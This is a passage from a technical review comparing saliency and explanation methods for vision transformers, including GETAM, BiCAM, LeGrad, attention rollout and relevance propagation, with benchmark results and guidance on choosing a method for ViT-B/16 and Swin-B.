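| LeGrad | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| BiCAM | 0.47 | 1.34 | −0.96 |

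Summing such products over several blocks also partly restores the bottleneck assumption. In the toy block from the discussion of layers, a map of the last block missed the 3 that the first patch had supplied earlier. That patch contributed a value of 1 in the earlier block, where the logit's gradient was 3, so including that block adds the missing 1 × 3 = 3. In a real ViT, the totals won't be exact with ordinary gradients, a separate problem that LibraGrad addresses.

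None of these changes restores the location assumption. Leem and Seo argue that attention matrices preserve patch positions whether a model uses a class token or pooling. An attention matrix does show which token supplied a value, but not which patches that token's content came from.

### GETAM, attention-guided CAM and LeGrad

Sun and colleagues trained a segmentation network on labels made from their maps, then measured its average overlap with true object outlines in the PASCAL VOC photographs. The score was 55.3% with CAM on a transformer, 62.5% with Grad-CAM, 69.1% with attention times gradient, and 71.7% with GETAM. These scores measure the maps only indirectly, because they are for the finished segmentation network, which also benefited from a separate detector of prominent objects. GETAM's 71.7% matches the result for a hybrid with convolutional layers, while a plain ViT reached 68.1%.

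Leem and Seo used the sigmoid because softmax exaggerates isolated peaks, which often fall on plain background. On ImageNet, their maps' average overlap with the objects' boxes was 52.1%, compared with 36.0% for attention rollout and 20.3% for Chefer and colleagues' method.

The sigmoid makes Attention-guided CAM violate implementation invariance, as LayerCAM does on signed features. Changing the bias of the key layer adds the same number to all of a token's dot products. This leaves the softmax and the network's output unchanged, but it changes the sigmoid values. If every dot product in the example were lower by 5, the grass would be 49% as bright as the dog instead of 28%.

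LeGrad computes a separate score at each block. It averages the block's output tokens, applies the classifier to the average, and takes the gradient of that score with respect to the block's attention weights. It then averages the positive gradients over heads and rows, and then over blocks. Because the scores at intermediate blocks differ from the model's final logit, LeGrad describes how class evidence builds up across blocks rather than dividing the final logit among patches.

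LeGrad nevertheless did well in the deletion test, where lower scores are better. On the ImageNet ViT-B/16, Bousselham and colleagues report 15.2 for LeGrad, 17.0 for Chefer and colleagues' method and 20.1 for attention rollout. LeGrad is also nearly as fast as Grad-CAM, producing 96 maps per second compared with 108.

### BiCAM and evidence against the class

BiCAM's map for one block is

Mⱼ = Σₕ αₕⱼ (vₕⱼ · wₕ),

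where h is the head, vₕⱼ is patch j's value vector, and wₕ is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the class token's attention output in that head. The weight αₕⱼ comes from softmax after dividing the dot products by a temperature of 2. BiCAM adds up the maps of the last eight of ViT-B/16's twelve blocks and never applies a ReLU.

Su and Luo keep negative values because they show what counts against a class. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for the elephant class "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reverses this. A method with a ReLU would make the zebra look as irrelevant to "tusker" as the grass. However, because the values describe small changes, a negative value doesn't prove that removing the zebra would raise the "tusker" score.

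To measure faithfulness, Su and Luo removed patches in both orders and subtracted the area for removing the most important first from the area for removing the least important first. A higher result is better:

| Method on ImageNet | Least important first | Most important first | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |
| Attention-guided CAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
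| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |

BiCAM's lead over attention-guided CAM comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first. That makes sense because BiCAM's map is signed, so it ranks patches that count against the class last. The lead was larger on images with two classes, where BiCAM's faithfulness was 0.463 against 0.427 on VOC and 0.441 against 0.414 on COCO.

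The ImageNet lead is small, and all the baseline scores match those in Leem and Seo's paper to four decimal places. If Su and Luo took the scores from there, part of the lead could come from a difference in setup. Leem and Seo removed pixels from images given to a ViT they had fine-tuned, while Su and Luo set whole patches to zero.

By contrast, dropping negative gradients improved LeGrad's score on the larger ViT-L/14 from 16.8 to 15.2 when the most relevant pixels were removed first (lower is better). The two results may be compatible. LeGrad doesn't multiply gradients by attention, so a large negative gradient can cancel real evidence even where the patch received almost no attention. Su and Luo didn't test BiCAM with a ReLU, which would be the direct comparison.

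BiCAM's settings favour localisation over faithfulness. On VOC, raising the temperature from 2 to 3 increased faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.490, and using all twelve blocks instead increased it to 0.475, but both changes reduced the map's overlap with the objects. At any temperature other than 1, the map also uses attention weights that differ from those in the network.

In *FocusViT*, Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) choose the first block automatically by maximising an insertion or deletion score on separate images. Their method had a higher faithfulness correlation than Grad-CAM on all five datasets, but the values were only 0.034 to 0.156, and this measure failed to separate methods in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. They also define the gradient as the gradient of the loss. With the usual classification loss, a positive gradient marks attention that makes the class less likely, so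 anyone reimplementing FocusViT needs to check the sign.

### Attention rollout and what attention weights mean

*Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows attention through the whole network without gradients. Nishankar and colleagues give it as

Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I,

where Aₗ is block l's attention matrix, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. The heatmap is the class token's row of the last R.

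Suppose the class token gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.4 to one patch and 0.1 to another, and each patch attends only to itself. The patches score 0.2 and 0.05 after one block, and 0.35 and 0.0875 after a second identical block.

Rollout covers every block and traces late tokens back to the input patches, so it addresses the bottleneck and location assumptions. But it assumes that information flows linearly and that attention and the residual connection always matter equally. Raghu and colleagues found that the residual connection dominates for patch tokens in later blocks. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the classifier, so it produces the same map for "dog" and "cat" on a given image.

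A more basic objection to every map made from attention weights alone is that large weights don't necessarily indicate high importance. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) cites Jain and Wallace and Serrano and Smith for this finding. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that different attention patterns can produce nearly identical predictions. For example, if two patches have the same value vector, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between them leaves the output unchanged but reverses their brightness on the map.

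Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention can be a plausible explanation without being the only one, and that researchers should test whether an alternative pattern is plausible for the model. According to *There is More to Attention* (2025), Bibal and colleagues likewise argue that attention can serve as *an* explanation. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) found empirically that attention-based methods are generally more faithful than others on ViTs, and better still when they use gradients and several layers.

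Using gradients addresses part of the objection. If a patch receives 90% of a head's attention but its value vector doesn't affect the logit, g · v is zero, and GETAM, attention-guided CAM and BiCAM give the patch no heat in that head. These methods still can't show whether the network could have reached the same prediction with a different attention pattern.

### Relevance propagation and input masking

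*Relevance propagation* starts with the class's logit and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Chefer and colleagues designed rules for attention and residual connections that keep the total constant. They also rescale the relevance of added terms, because the two terms in a sum such as 1,001 − 1,000 = 1 would otherwise receive relevance of 1,001 and −1,000. They then multiply each block's relevance by its attention gradients, set negative products to zero, and combine the blocks as rollout does. The final map is class-specific and assigns relevance to the input patches, but its values no longer add up to the logit.

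On images with object outlines, the method had an average overlap of 62.0%, compared with 55.4% for rollout and 40.8% for the attention version of Grad-CAM. However, it needs special code for every type of layer, and it is slower than BiCAM, which Su and Luo measured as 8.4 times as fast.

Masking methods such as RISE avoid all four assumptions, but they are slow and their results depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Jia and colleagues sensibly use RISE offline to check maps from faster methods.

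### Which methods work without a class token

Many of the attention methods rely on the class token's row of the attention matrix, which Swin lacks. Swin's attention matrices also don't share one set of tokens, because it computes attention within windows and merges patches.

| Method | Pooled ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | exact if LayerNorm comes before the average | exact at the final LayerNorm |
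| GETAM | not as published | not as published |
| LeGrad | the published variant needs an attention pooler | no published adaptation |
| BiCAM | needs a substitute for the class token's row | adapted, but with example images only |
| Attention rollout | possible with an average over all rows | undefined, according to Nishankar and colleagues |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | needs a substitute for the class token's row | works poorly |
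| RISE and occlusion | yes | yes |

*Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (2023) evaluates Chefer and colleagues' method and proposes using statistics from the LayerNorms instead.

An *attention pooler* replaces the class token with a learned query that attends to the final patch tokens. Bousselham and colleagues applied LeGrad to SigLIP, an image-text model with an attention pooler. LeGrad scored 17.6 in the deletion test, compared with 33.5 for Grad-CAM. However, every method they tried on SigLIP highlighted the same background regions whatever the text. They removed these regions by computing a map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and deleting its highest-valued positions from the other maps. This makes the maps easier to read but doesn't establish that the model didn't use those tokens.

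### A decision for ViT-B/16 and one for Swin-B

Suppose a hospital uses a ViT-B/16 with a class token, and a doctor wants to know why it chose one diagnosis over another. Switching to a pooled model would require retraining, and the new model couldn't be used to explain the original model's decision. Attention rollout would give the same map for both diagnoses. A signed attention map such as BiCAM's is a reasonable first choice because it takes one forward and one backward pass and can show evidence against a diagnosis.

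The user should then test the map by hiding patches of the image. For example, if hiding the 20 highest-scoring patches lowers the logit from 9 to 4, while hiding 20 random patches lowers it only to 8.5 on average, the highest-scoring patches matter to the prediction. If the two drops are similar, RISE is worth the extra computation.

For a pooled Swin-B, plain CAM at the final LayerNorm is the better start, because the classifier already provides the weights that other CAM methods estimate, and the attention methods are undefined, unsuitable or barely tested. However, a cell's evidence may come from pixels elsewhere in the image. Suppose the 49 cell scores total 200 on the object and 94 on the background, which gives a logit of 294/49 = 6. If hiding the object reduces the background total to 20, most of the background's 94 depended on the object. The high-scoring background cells are then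 best read as places where Swin stored evidence, and occlusion or RISE can help find the pixels it came from.
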